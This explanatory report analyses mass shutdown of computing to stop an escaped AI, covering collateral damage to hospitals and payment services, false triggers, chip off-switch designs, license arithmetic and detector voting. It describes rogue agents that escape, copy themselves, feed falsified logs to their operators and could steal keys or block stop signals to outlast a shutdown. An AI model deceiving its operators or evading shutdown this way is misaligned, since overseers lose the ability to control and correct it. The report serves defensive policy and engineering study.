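# Collateral damage and false triggers in the mass shutdown of computing

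## What mass compute disablement is and the two ways it can do harm

Mass compute disablement means stopping many chips, data centers or cloud regions at once, without first separating the dangerous workload from the rest. Compute is the processing hardware, and the time on it, that AI systems and other software need to run. A workload is a program or service running on that hardware, such as a hospital's records system or an AI model answering requests. Mass disablement appears mostly in plans for an AI system that has escaped its operators' control and that nobody can stop by ordinary means. It would also stop the large amount of unrelated software that runs on the same hardware.

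Suppose an AI agent is running without authorization on machines rented from a large cloud provider. (*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities, defines an agent as an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks "with little to no human oversight".) The agent has obtained one customer's login and has been starting new machines for itself. The same site, a group of data centers, also runs a hospital's patient records and a payment firm's card approval service. An official with the power to order a shutdown has an hour-old list of forty machines the agent has used, but nobody knows whether the list is complete. Stopping only those forty may leave the agent running on another machine, while stopping the whole site would stop the agent there but also shut down the hospital's records and the card payments.

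Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, work through a similar case. Their agent belongs to a mid-sized firm and runs on leased capacity at a colocation data center, a building where many companies rent space for servers. Over several weeks it gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and feeds its own firm falsified logs. They deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles they wanted to study if civilization were at risk. The choice also matters for collateral damage, which is harm to people and services that were not the target. Almost any damage looks acceptable if it prevents extinction, but a day without hospital records may not be acceptable to stop an extortion scheme.

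### Why unrelated customers share machines

Large AI models run mainly on accelerators, chips specialized for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Most business software, including most of what a hospital or a payment firm runs, uses general-purpose processors. Switching off only the accelerators might therefore stop large AI models while leaving most other software running.

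That works only in part. A server that holds accelerators also holds general processors, and both depend on the same building, network and power. The hospital may itself rent accelerators to help read scans, and the payment firm may rent them to detect fraud. The agent is also more than a model. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law governs the halting of machines, that a model's output becomes an action only when an ordinary program executes it. When a model is asked to send an email, it outputs a request, and a program that has access to the email account sends the message. Such a program can run on a general processor in one place while the model runs on accelerators in another, so cutting off either one stops the agent only until it finds a replacement.

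A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a provider runs and sells as a unit. Its customers, called tenants, share the provider's machines, network or management systems, mostly to save money. Their demand peaks at different hours, so a shared pool leaves less hardware idle than if each bought its own machines, and none of them has to build a data center. Software barriers keep tenants from reading one another's data, but tenants still share power feeds.

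Tenants also share the control plane, the software a provider uses to start, stop, authorize and configure machines. It is the obvious tool for shutting down only the targeted machines, since it records which account started each one. But that record is reliable only if the provider knows who controls each account. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent creates new credentials under its firm's verified billing relationship, and no complete inventory of its access exists. In the control plane, the agent's machines look like those of a paying customer.

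### Where compute can be cut

There are six main points at which someone can cut off compute:

- Account: the provider suspends one customer, which affects nobody else except the people who relied on that customer's service.
- Model: the developer or host stops serving one AI model, which ends every use of it, harmless ones included, and leaves other software running.
- Chip: a command or a lapsed permission disables particular accelerators, which stops every workload on them, whoever the tenant is.
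- Facility: the operator shuts down a data center, which stops every tenant in the building, including those who never used an accelerator.
- Network: carriers disconnect a site or a region, which leaves the machines running but puts every service on them out of reach from outside.
- Electricity supply: a utility cuts the power, which on a dedicated line reaches one site and on a shared part of the grid also reaches the homes and clinics nearby.

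These methods are listed only roughly in order of increasing reach. Withdrawing a model with hundreds of millions of users affects far more people than closing a small data center. A wide enough power cut could black out a district while the targeted data center keeps running on generators. Colgan and colleagues report that on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that severed their grid connection, and they rate cutting power from the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

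Mass disablement begins at some point beyond the shutdown of a single facility. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses into three classes of rising severity, which serve as steps of escalation when the AI is working against its operators. The lowest class includes measures up to the disruption of one data center. The middle class includes shutting down compute clusters or whole cloud regions. The highest takes down power and production across society, which would likely harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. He expects that closing two or three data centers will rarely be the right response, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread widely. If he is right, the response would jump from one site to very many, and officials would have little chance to test a medium-sized shutdown first.

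### Why anyone would want so blunt a tool

Shutting down only the hardware a rogue AI is using requires locating that hardware, which may not be possible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts finding the physical hardware first in its list of emergency measures. In its optimistic case, the AI has reached a limited number of data centers that are easy to locate and shut off. In its pessimistic case, many copies run on consumer machines or on a botnet, a network of computers that an intruder controls without the owners' knowledge, and tracking them down could be "effectively impossible". Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so the places where an escaped system could run are, as Colgan and colleagues note, smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have produced it. Gruetzemacher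 concludes in a footnote that where nobody can identify the AI's hardware, indiscriminate disruption of infrastructure "may be necessary, if not likely".

The agent's ability to copy itself adds time pressure. Gruetzemacher describes a short phase in which a highly capable system has broken free but still depends on identifiable machines, because it has not yet set up redundant copies elsewhere. A region-wide shutdown might end the incident during that phase but fail a day later. On this view, taking an hour to separate the agent's machines from the hospital's gives the agent another hour to copy itself elsewhere.

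These worries became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI named its own models as the attacker five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two days later, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and other bills followed in September. The Act was still in committee in late November, when Broadband Breakfast published *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

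In a detail that resembles the official's problem, the agent ran code on machines belonging to Modal, a cloud provider. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters, in a remark that Willison (2026) reproduced, that a customer had left open an address through which anyone on the internet could run code in its sandboxes (isolated compartments for running programs). The agent, the account and the hardware therefore belonged to three different companies. Closing the open address would have ended the agent's use of Modal's machines, while switching off Modal would also have ended the work of every other Modal customer.

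It is less clear that the incident supports building a more powerful shutdown mechanism. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own technical report, that the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The delay came from failing to notice the signs or to act on them, and a more powerful mechanism would not have shortened it.

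The argument for a blunt shutdown also weakens if an AI spreads too fast. Colgan and colleagues concede that shutting down is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other machines before anyone can detect it and issue an order. Closing cloud regions does little against copies on home computers. Mass disablement is therefore useful only after the AI has spread too far for a targeted shutdown and before it has spread beyond the hardware that authorities can reach. Nobody knows how wide that window is, or whether officials could tell during an incident that they were in it.

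The shutdown would not be brief either. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes it. If the machines are restarted before neutralization, the AI may restart with them. The hospital in the opening case would have to wait until someone had checked that its region was free of the AI. If the AI hides copies of itself, that check could take far longer than switching the machines off did.

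### Two different harms

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the simple case for an off switch: people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Mass disablement is meant to work without precise tracing, so it depends more on the other two assumptions, which can fail in different ways.

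A shutdown can be justified by a real emergency and still stop too much, such as a hospital's access to its records. A shutdown can also be triggered when there is no emergency. This is called a false trigger, and no benefit offsets the damage it does.

The two harms need different remedies, which partly conflict. Shutting down fewer systems, or exempting hospitals, limits the damage of a justified shutdown. Preventing a false trigger requires authentication of commands, better evidence and perhaps a second signature. But the AI may spread during these checks, so that the eventual shutdown has to be wider. Gruetzemacher requires "extremely high-confidence verification" before the most severe class of shutdown, but admits that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly. He doesn't resolve this conflict, and it is hard to see how anyone could in a fast-moving incident.

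Perez begins with the escalator. Its red stop button can fail because nobody presses it, or because somebody presses it without cause and the sudden halt injures riders. So far AI has mostly had the first kind of failure. Of the 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm that Perez analyzed, roughly 80 percent involved no stop at all, which is a fair reason not to worry only about overreaction. But the incidents include deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and two language models classified the incidents. They also can't be used to estimate how often a switch for a whole cloud region would fire wrongly, since no such switch was in use.

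False triggers differ in where the error occurs. An accidental trigger is a fault. For example, accelerators that need regularly renewed permission to run might all stop because the server that issues the permissions has crashed. Such devices are fail-closed, meaning that they stop when they lose contact with the system that authorizes them, while fail-open devices keep running. Gruetzemacher recommends the fail-closed design for automatic shutdown mechanisms, with disconnection as the default if the mechanism itself is compromised. This is sound, because otherwise an AI could escape shutdown by attacking the mechanism. But it also means that users lose service when the safety equipment breaks down. Off-switches for chips involve the same trade-off.

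A forged trigger starts with a fake command or fake evidence of an emergency. Perez cites a very small documented case in which a stranger, only by changing his display name to match that of an agent's owner, got the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A national shutdown system would presumably check more than a display name, but anyone who could imitate its commands could shut down every tenant at once. An attacker who could not imitate them might try faking the emergency instead.

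In a mistaken trigger, the order is genuine but based on a false belief, so authenticating it doesn't prevent the harm. Hugging Face's attackers went unnamed for five days after the disclosure. If an official had wrongly decided during that time that a foreign group was attacking from some cloud region, and had ordered that region shut down, the order would have carried valid signatures and shut down the wrong machines.

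People can also still disagree afterwards about whether an order was a mistake. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. According to Perez, the two sides never agreed on, among other things, what evidence was needed to justify the stop.

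No government or company has yet carried out a mass disablement, so all evidence about its effects is indirect. Published designs for chip off-switches show which faults and forgeries could, in theory, trigger them. Probability theory gives the share of alarms that would be false, given assumptions about how rare real emergencies are and how accurate the detector is. Surveys show which hospitals, banks and utilities depend on shared hardware. Records of cloud outages show what stopped when a region failed, although engineers in those cases were trying to restore service, which a shutdown order would forbid. Studies of large computer failures estimate the harm. False alarms in other warning systems and past orders to cut off a service involved real decisions under pressure, but the technologies only partly resemble cloud computing. Other evidence comes from draft laws and simulated crises.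 *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which a simulated committee of senior US security officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can show what officials might order, but not what would stop working as a result.

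## How off-switches in chips could stop the wrong machines

An off-switch inside an accelerator would work wherever the chip was, including in a data center whose owner refused to cooperate. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one, but engineers have published designs detailed enough to show which faults would stop the wrong machines. The two basic designs are a license design, in which a chip runs only while it holds a recent signed permission, and a command design, in which a chip runs until it receives a signed order to stop.

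### A chip that runs only with permission

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a license design that a manufacturer could install by updating firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip. It relies on digital signatures. A regulator uses a secret number, the private key, to sign messages. The chip stores a matching public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to make one. The process has four steps:

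1. The regulator signs a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
2. When the chip starts, it reads the file and checks the signature, the chip's identity and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any license already used.
3. If the file passes, the chip adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
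4. At zero the chip halts and checks for another license. Without one it reports an error and does no computation.

Petrie's example license allows a million billion (10^15) cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, that lasts just under seven days.

To shut chips down, the regulator stops issuing licenses. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose this as a "pause button" for governments. Renewals could be automatic in normal times, and the regulator would deny them in a crisis.

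An attacker with good laboratory equipment might defeat firmware licensing at a single point. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through each accelerator. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a license signed for that number, so nobody can reuse an old license. While its allowance lasts, the block performs a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. On an H100, a widely used NVIDIA accelerator, 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the space.

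The same redundancy makes false stops more likely. The design works because a fault in any small part of a chip spoils the whole computation, so one block that locks by mistake could spoil it too. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance per year of locking wrongly, independently of the others, about one chip in a hundred would fail each year. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work and expects the usual chip-testing methods to control the risk. Those methods would have to be very good, because a design flaw would be in every chip of that generation.

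### A chip that stops on command

In a command design, by contrast, chips run until an authority orders them to stop. The authority writes an order naming the chips, signs it and sends it over the network. Each named chip checks the signature, checks a counter so that it can reject an old order that someone has resent, and then shuts down. If the network or the authority's server fails, the chip keeps running.

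Petrie rejects this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places that are shielded and disconnected from the internet. A rogue AI that controlled its machines' network connection could block the signal in the same way. The hospital's machines would still receive it, because their operators have no reason to block it. A broad stop command might therefore shut down most of the uninvolved machines and leave the rogue AI running.

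### What exists and what is on paper

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. It rates off-switches embedded in chips as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips carried them.

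Several of the parts needed for an off-switch already exist. Before an H100 starts, a security component verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, blocks older versions and can reject revoked keys. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed report stating which software it is running. Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's public documents that the H100 has the main features that firmware licensing needs, and guessed that a proof of concept would take three months. He could not tell how much secure memory was free for recording used licenses. The closest commercial product in Ansari's survey is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features under license.

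So a firmware switch could arrive years before an embedded one. Neither has an operating record, and the failures below are inferred from their designs.

### Routes to a false trigger

The most obvious way an off-switch could stop the wrong machines is through an outage of the license server or the network leading to it. Petrie proposes issuing licenses that last for days and planning other ways to deliver them, including satellite links and couriers carrying storage devices.

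Restarts undermine that remedy. In the embedded design, the allowance is zero whenever the power comes on, so a chip that restarts during an outage stays off, even if it received a license recently. If a power failure hit a whole region, every chip there would need a new license at once when the power returned. The load is heavy even on an ordinary day. In a side calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day, for a total of two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 per second.

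The firmware design copes better with an outage because owners can store spare licenses on the chip. But spare licenses would also let a rogue operator keep going after the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that owners have used their old licenses before sending more. Limiting stockpiles this way would also reduce a hospital's protection against an outage.

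If licenses carry expiry dates, a faulty clock that jumps ahead a year makes every license look expired. Petrie avoids this by counting cycles instead of using dates, but the cycle counter can also fail. To catch tampering, his firmware design compares several meters and discards the remaining allowance if they disagree, so a single broken meter could have the same effect. The embedded design may include detectors that reset the allowance when they sense an attack on the chip's voltage. An ordinary electrical disturbance in a building might set off many of these detectors at once.

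A forgotten certificate renewal could halt the authority's service, as has happened to other systems. The public key stored in Petrie's chips has no expiry date, but the authority's servers would probably identify themselves to one another with certificates that do. Losing the private key would be far worse. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. The embedded design fixes the public key in the circuit, which prevents tampering but also means that nobody can replace the key in a finished chip.

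A revocation list names keys or chips that the system should no longer trust. If someone wrongly added the key behind the current H100 firmware to such a list, healthy chips might fail to start. Licensing would add a second list. Petrie suggests that a regulator whose inspectors found chips missing could stop licensing them, so a clerical error about which chips were missing would shut down an innocent owner's chips, even though every signature was valid.

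A thief who steals a command key can stop every chip that accepts it. A stolen licensing key only lets the thief keep chips running, but the authority then has to retire the key, which also stops other owners' chips if they accept no other key. Petrie proposes different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit how many chips are affected by a theft or by the retirement of a stolen key.

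An insider at the licensing authority could withhold renewals from chosen customers or delete keys. The damage would spread over days, which leaves some time to notice. An insider who could sign stop commands could do damage within minutes. Petrie also warns that employees of the chip manufacturer could get altered firmware signed. That firmware could contain any rule about when to stop.

A rogue AI might also use the switch against everyone else. With access to a licensing authority's systems, it could copy the private key and then destroy the authority's copies, so that its own chips kept running while the licenses on other chips expired. With access to a command key, it could stop the machines that defenders were using to track it. Either attack would have to defeat the secure key storage and distributed backups that Petrie recommends, and nobody has tested whether an AI could do that.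 His security goals include preventing anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work, but most of the attacks he analyzes are attempts to keep a chip running without permission.

### How long a license should last

License length determines how much harm a license server outage does. Suppose licenses last 7 days, expiry times fall evenly across the week, and the server is down for 2 days. If chips renew only at expiry, the 2/7 (about 29 percent) whose licenses end during the outage will stop. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, about 28,600 would be off by the end of the second day.

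If chips instead renew halfway through, when 3.5 days remain, every chip enters the outage with between 3.5 and 7 days left, so none stops during a 2-day outage. The first chips shut off after 3.5 days, about 43 percent are off after 5 days, and all are off after 7 days.

| License length | Stopped by a 2-day outage, renewing at expiry | Stopped by a 2-day outage, renewing at half-life | Time a chip keeps running after the authority refuses renewal, renewing at half-life |
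|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 0.5 to 1 day |
| 4 days | 50% | 0% | 2 to 4 days |
| 7 days | 29% | 0% | 3.5 to 7 days |
| 30 days | 7% | 0% | 15 to 30 days |

The last column shows the drawback of this protection. A chip receives no new license during an outage or after the authority has decided to shut it down, so a license long enough to keep a hospital's chips running through an outage also keeps a rogue AI's chips running for just as long after a refusal. Shorter licenses stop the AI sooner but make every outage more dangerous. Gruetzemacher's scenario, in which a regional shutdown might succeed today and fail tomorrow, would need licenses lasting hours, and a one-day failure of the license server would then disable chips en masse.

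A designer could try to avoid this by adding a second signal. With long licenses and a stop command, reachable chips would shut down at once and hidden ones when their licenses expired. But someone could forge a stop command and shut down the wrong chips. A signed notice could instead let chips keep running through an outage, but a rogue AI that obtained one could use it to keep running after being refused a license.

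These figures also leave out restarts and assume that each chip's work is independent, but large models often run across all eight accelerators in a server. If the eight licenses expired at independent times and chips renewed only at expiry, the chance that all eight kept working through the 2-day outage would be (5/7)^8, or about 7 percent. Giving all the chips in a server the same expiry time, and spreading the times across servers, would be better.

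### Fail-closed, fail-open and permanent damage

License designs are fail-closed, and the command design described above is fail-open. Fail-closed behavior suits a stolen chip or a machine that a rogue AI controls, but not a machine that reads emergency scans. In a cloud region, the same accelerator may run a rogue AI one day and read emergency scans another, and its firmware has no dependable record of which job it is doing.

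A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a US research institute, in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. That might be enough to save data and close programs properly, but a scan analysis that normally takes one minute would take an hour and 40 minutes. A rogue AI with 100,000 slowed chips would still have the computing power of 1,000 chips at full speed.

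Whether a shutdown can be reversed matters as much as when it happens. If the chip is only locked, the harm from a false trigger ends once a valid license arrives. Some designs instead disable the chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses inside it if sensors detect physical tampering. This protects against an AI that later obtains the signing key, which could reopen a lock but not repair a fuse. But a false alarm would then destroy hardware that might take months to replace. Blowing fuses may be a reasonable response to someone cutting into a single chip, but it is hard to justify for a signal that reaches a whole region, because so many of the faults above would look like a genuine order.

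### NVIDIA's objection and the replies

In August 2025 NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI accelerators, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues against building any such switch. It begins by listing the systems at stake, which include CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic management, self-driving cars, supercomputers and game consoles. It calls a built-in control "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since anyone who learned to operate it could disable these systems. NVIDIA argues that good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and that a kill switch deliberately adds such a weakness. It also points out that the law has required companies to fix vulnerabilities, and that industry and governments rushed to repair Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in general-purpose processors.

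NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave officials access through keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the official access damaged users' trust. NVIDIA expects kill switches to damage trust in American technology in the same way. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses and controls that feature. NVIDIA's alternative is open software for diagnosis, monitoring and repair that customers use knowingly.

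NVIDIA sells the chips in question, and the uses it lists go beyond those most proposals would affect. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule limited to those chips would not affect the processor inside a CT scanner, but it would affect a hospital that rents accelerators to interpret the scans. NVIDIA also argues mainly against secret controls, whereas Petrie's designs are public. The point about single weaknesses still holds, because a public license server can fail as completely as a secret one.

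One answer to that point is to require several signers. Petrie suggests that two out of three regulators might have to sign each license, so that one stolen key could not produce a valid license and one absent regulator could not stop the chips. This gives limited protection against false triggers, because the signers must agree to keep the chips running, and any two of the three could cause a shutdown by failing to act. If every participating government had to approve, any one of them could cause a shutdown this way. Protecting against false shutdowns requires a rule that several signers must agree to stop the chips, and even that would fail if enough of them made the same mistake. Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control over AI training runs, a related scheme, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open question.

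Staggered expiry is easier to build, but it changes how the harm is distributed more than its average size. If all 7-day licenses expired at the same moment, a 2-day outage starting at a random time would have a 2/7 chance of stopping every chip. If the expiry times were spread evenly, the same outage would be certain to stop 2/7 of the chips. That is usually better, since a provider can move urgent work to the machines still running, but renewing licenses early does more to prevent the loss.

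A local override would let someone at the site keep a chip running for a limited time without the authority's approval. Petrie's embedded design includes neither this nor staggered expiry. The override would have to be a physical control, because a rogue AI could use a software one too. It would suit a hospital with its own machines, but a hospital that rents computing has no staff at the server, so the cloud provider would hold the override. Using it might also keep the AI running on the same hardware. Of the three replies, the override is the only one that helps once the authority has made a mistake, but it is also the easiest to abuse.

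### Chip security law and location checks

US law is moving toward tracking chips but so far does not require a switch to stop them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to prevent smuggling to countries such as China. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and accepts periodic on-site audits as one way to meet it.

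An early plan went further and would have created a fail-closed switch. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The draft Act dropped that idea, though a later study could still lead to its return. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the draft as barring any feature that disables a chip without due process and leaving performance throttling to that study.

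The industry has disagreed about whether even tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the Act, points to working prototypes on H100 chips.

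NVIDIA then acted without waiting for the law. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software only reads data from the servers and sends it to NVIDIA, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and NVIDIA says it already covers more than 100,000 accelerators. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. It had earlier denied that its location service contained a kill switch (Wccftech, *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU*).

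Location checks can serve as an off-switch through "region locking", which Ansari describes as disabling a chip whose location can't be verified. One way to check location is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. Congestion or a damaged cable lengthens the delay, which raises that maximum by about 100 kilometers for each extra millisecond on optical fiber. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the nearest part of Malaysia. A region lock that treated an uncertain location as a violation could shut down chips that had never moved.

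## The arithmetic of false alarms and missed emergencies

An official who receives an alarm about an escaped AI needs to know how likely it is to be true. That depends on how often real emergencies occur, how many of them the detector catches, and how often it raises an alarm when there is no emergency. Nobody knows these numbers for an AI that has escaped control, so every probability, cost and benefit in the worked example below is invented. The example shows only how such numbers interact.

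### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Suppose a real emergency has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting on any given day, or about once in 274 years. A detector catches 99 percent of real emergencies and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 100,000 days there would be about one real emergency, which the detector would almost certainly catch, and about ten false alarms. So only about one alarm in eleven is real. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact figure:

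p = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

The alarm is still very informative, since it raises the probability of an emergency from 0.001 percent to 9 percent. But an official who hears that the detector is "99 percent accurate" and concludes that the alarm is 99 percent likely to be true has ignored how rare emergencies are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch for hackers, because intrusions are rare. The same is true here, since a detector that caught every emergency would raise the 9.0 percent only to 9.1 percent, while one with a tenth as many false alarms would raise it to about 50 percent.

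One false alarm in 10,000 days is also a strict standard, because a detector that checks once a second makes 864 million checks in that time. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes a similar problem for data centers in space, with 100,000 sensor channels tested every second. Keeping purely statistical false alerts to one every ten days requires an error rate below about 1 in 86 billion per test, and limits that strict can make slowly developing faults hard to detect. A rogue AI that spread slowly might escape notice for the same reason.

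The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the hardest input to estimate. With the same detector, 1 percent of alarms would be real if emergencies came once in a million days, and 91 percent if they came once in a thousand days. In August 2026, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the security think tank IST, placed three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of IST's scale for loss-of-control risk. But these lesser incidents don't show how often an emergency serious enough to justify closing a cloud region would occur.

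The detector may also be less accurate in use than its figures indicate. *CURA* (2026) describes alarms for AI agents that operate a computer. When conditions changed, the rate of false alarms tripled, which in the example above would cut the chance that an alarm is real from 9 percent to about 3 percent. The alarms caught 61 percent of failures in tasks that used several applications but only 22 percent in browser tasks. The missed failures typically ended quickly, with the agent confidently claiming success. These were failures at ordinary tasks, so the percentages don't directly measure how well a detector would catch escapes, but a detector for escapes would have even fewer real cases to train on.

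### Two detectors and what they share

The usual remedy is to require a second detector to confirm the alarm. If two detectors like the one above are independent, both give a false alarm on the same day once in 100 million days, and a joint alarm is true about 99.9 percent of the time. However, the pair misses about 2 percent of real emergencies instead of 1 percent, because the alarm fails if either detector misses the emergency.

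Suppose that a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from causes that set off both. Joint false alarms then occur once in 100,000 days, as often as real emergencies, and the chance that a joint alarm is true falls to about half. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or deception defeats several safeguards that people had assumed were independent. The second detector still cuts false alarms, but by a factor of ten instead of ten thousand.

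A tenth is a plausible share for industrial equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended assuming that 11 to 20 percent of component failures have shared causes, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 percent in an earlier handbook. For gas and fire detectors, the figure rose from 7 to 15 percent. Their data cover devices that would have failed to respond to a real emergency, and false alarms may have different shared causes. For example, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

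Detectors for rogue AI could share causes of failure that are harder to find than a bad batch of valves. Two monitoring firms might read the same log files, or use the same language model to interpret them. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent feeds its own firm falsified logs, which would mislead every detector that relied on them.

### Spurious trips and voting

Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for chemical plants and oil platforms call a false trigger a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, distinguish three events. A spurious operation is one component acting without cause, such as a single sensor reporting a fire. A spurious trip occurs when enough components do this to carry out the safety function. A spurious shutdown occurs when part or all of the plant stops as a result. For a cloud region, these would correspond to one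 false detector reading, a false shutdown order that passes every check, and the region shutting down.

Some false alarms come from working sensors. A flame detector may mistake reflected sunlight for fire, or correctly detect a welder's flame. Monitors for rogue AI could fail in both ways. They might flag a surge of legitimate traffic, or an authorized security test in which agents really are attacking something. In these cases, a second detector of the same kind would probably raise the same alarm, so it would help less than a person who knows that a test is under way.

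The international standard IEC 61508 classifies a spurious activation as a "safe failure" because it normally leaves the equipment in a safe state. That makes sense for a closed pipeline but much less for a hospital without its records. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that even in industry a spurious activation can be dangerous, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving. A related standard for process plants, IEC 61511, requires designers to state the maximum acceptable rate of spurious trips for each safety function. Ye (2020) says in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that engineers often ignore this requirement, and warns that operators who lose trust in a system after too many spurious trips may bypass it, temporarily or for good.

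To limit both false and missed trips, engineers have several sensors vote. Under a one-of-two rule either sensor can trip the system, under two-of-two both must agree, and under two-of-three any two are enough. Suppose each sensor has a small daily chance f of a false alarm and a chance m of missing a real emergency. If the sensors are independent, a one-of-two system has a daily chance of about 2f of a false trip and misses about m² of emergencies. The corresponding figures are about f² and 2m for two-of-two, and about 3f² and 3m² for two-of-three. The table shows the results for the invented detector, first with independent errors and then with a tenth of errors affecting every detector at once.

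| Rule | False trips, independent errors | Emergencies missed, independent errors | False trips, a tenth shared | Emergencies missed, a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% |
| One of two | 1 in 5,000 days | 0.01% | about 1 in 5,000 days | 0.1% |
| Two of two | 1 in 100 million days | 2% | 1 in 100,000 days | 2% |
| Two of three | 1 in 33 million days | 0.03% | 1 in 100,000 days | 0.1% |

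Two-of-three voting is appealing because it keeps both false trips and missed emergencies low, but shared errors limit it as much as they limit two-of-two. In Ye's simplified formula, the false-trip rate of any rule that needs at least two votes is the shared fraction of errors times the rate for one sensor. Once two sensors must agree, adding more of the same kind barely reduces false trips. It helps more to add a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as a meter on the building's power supply alongside a program that reads server logs.

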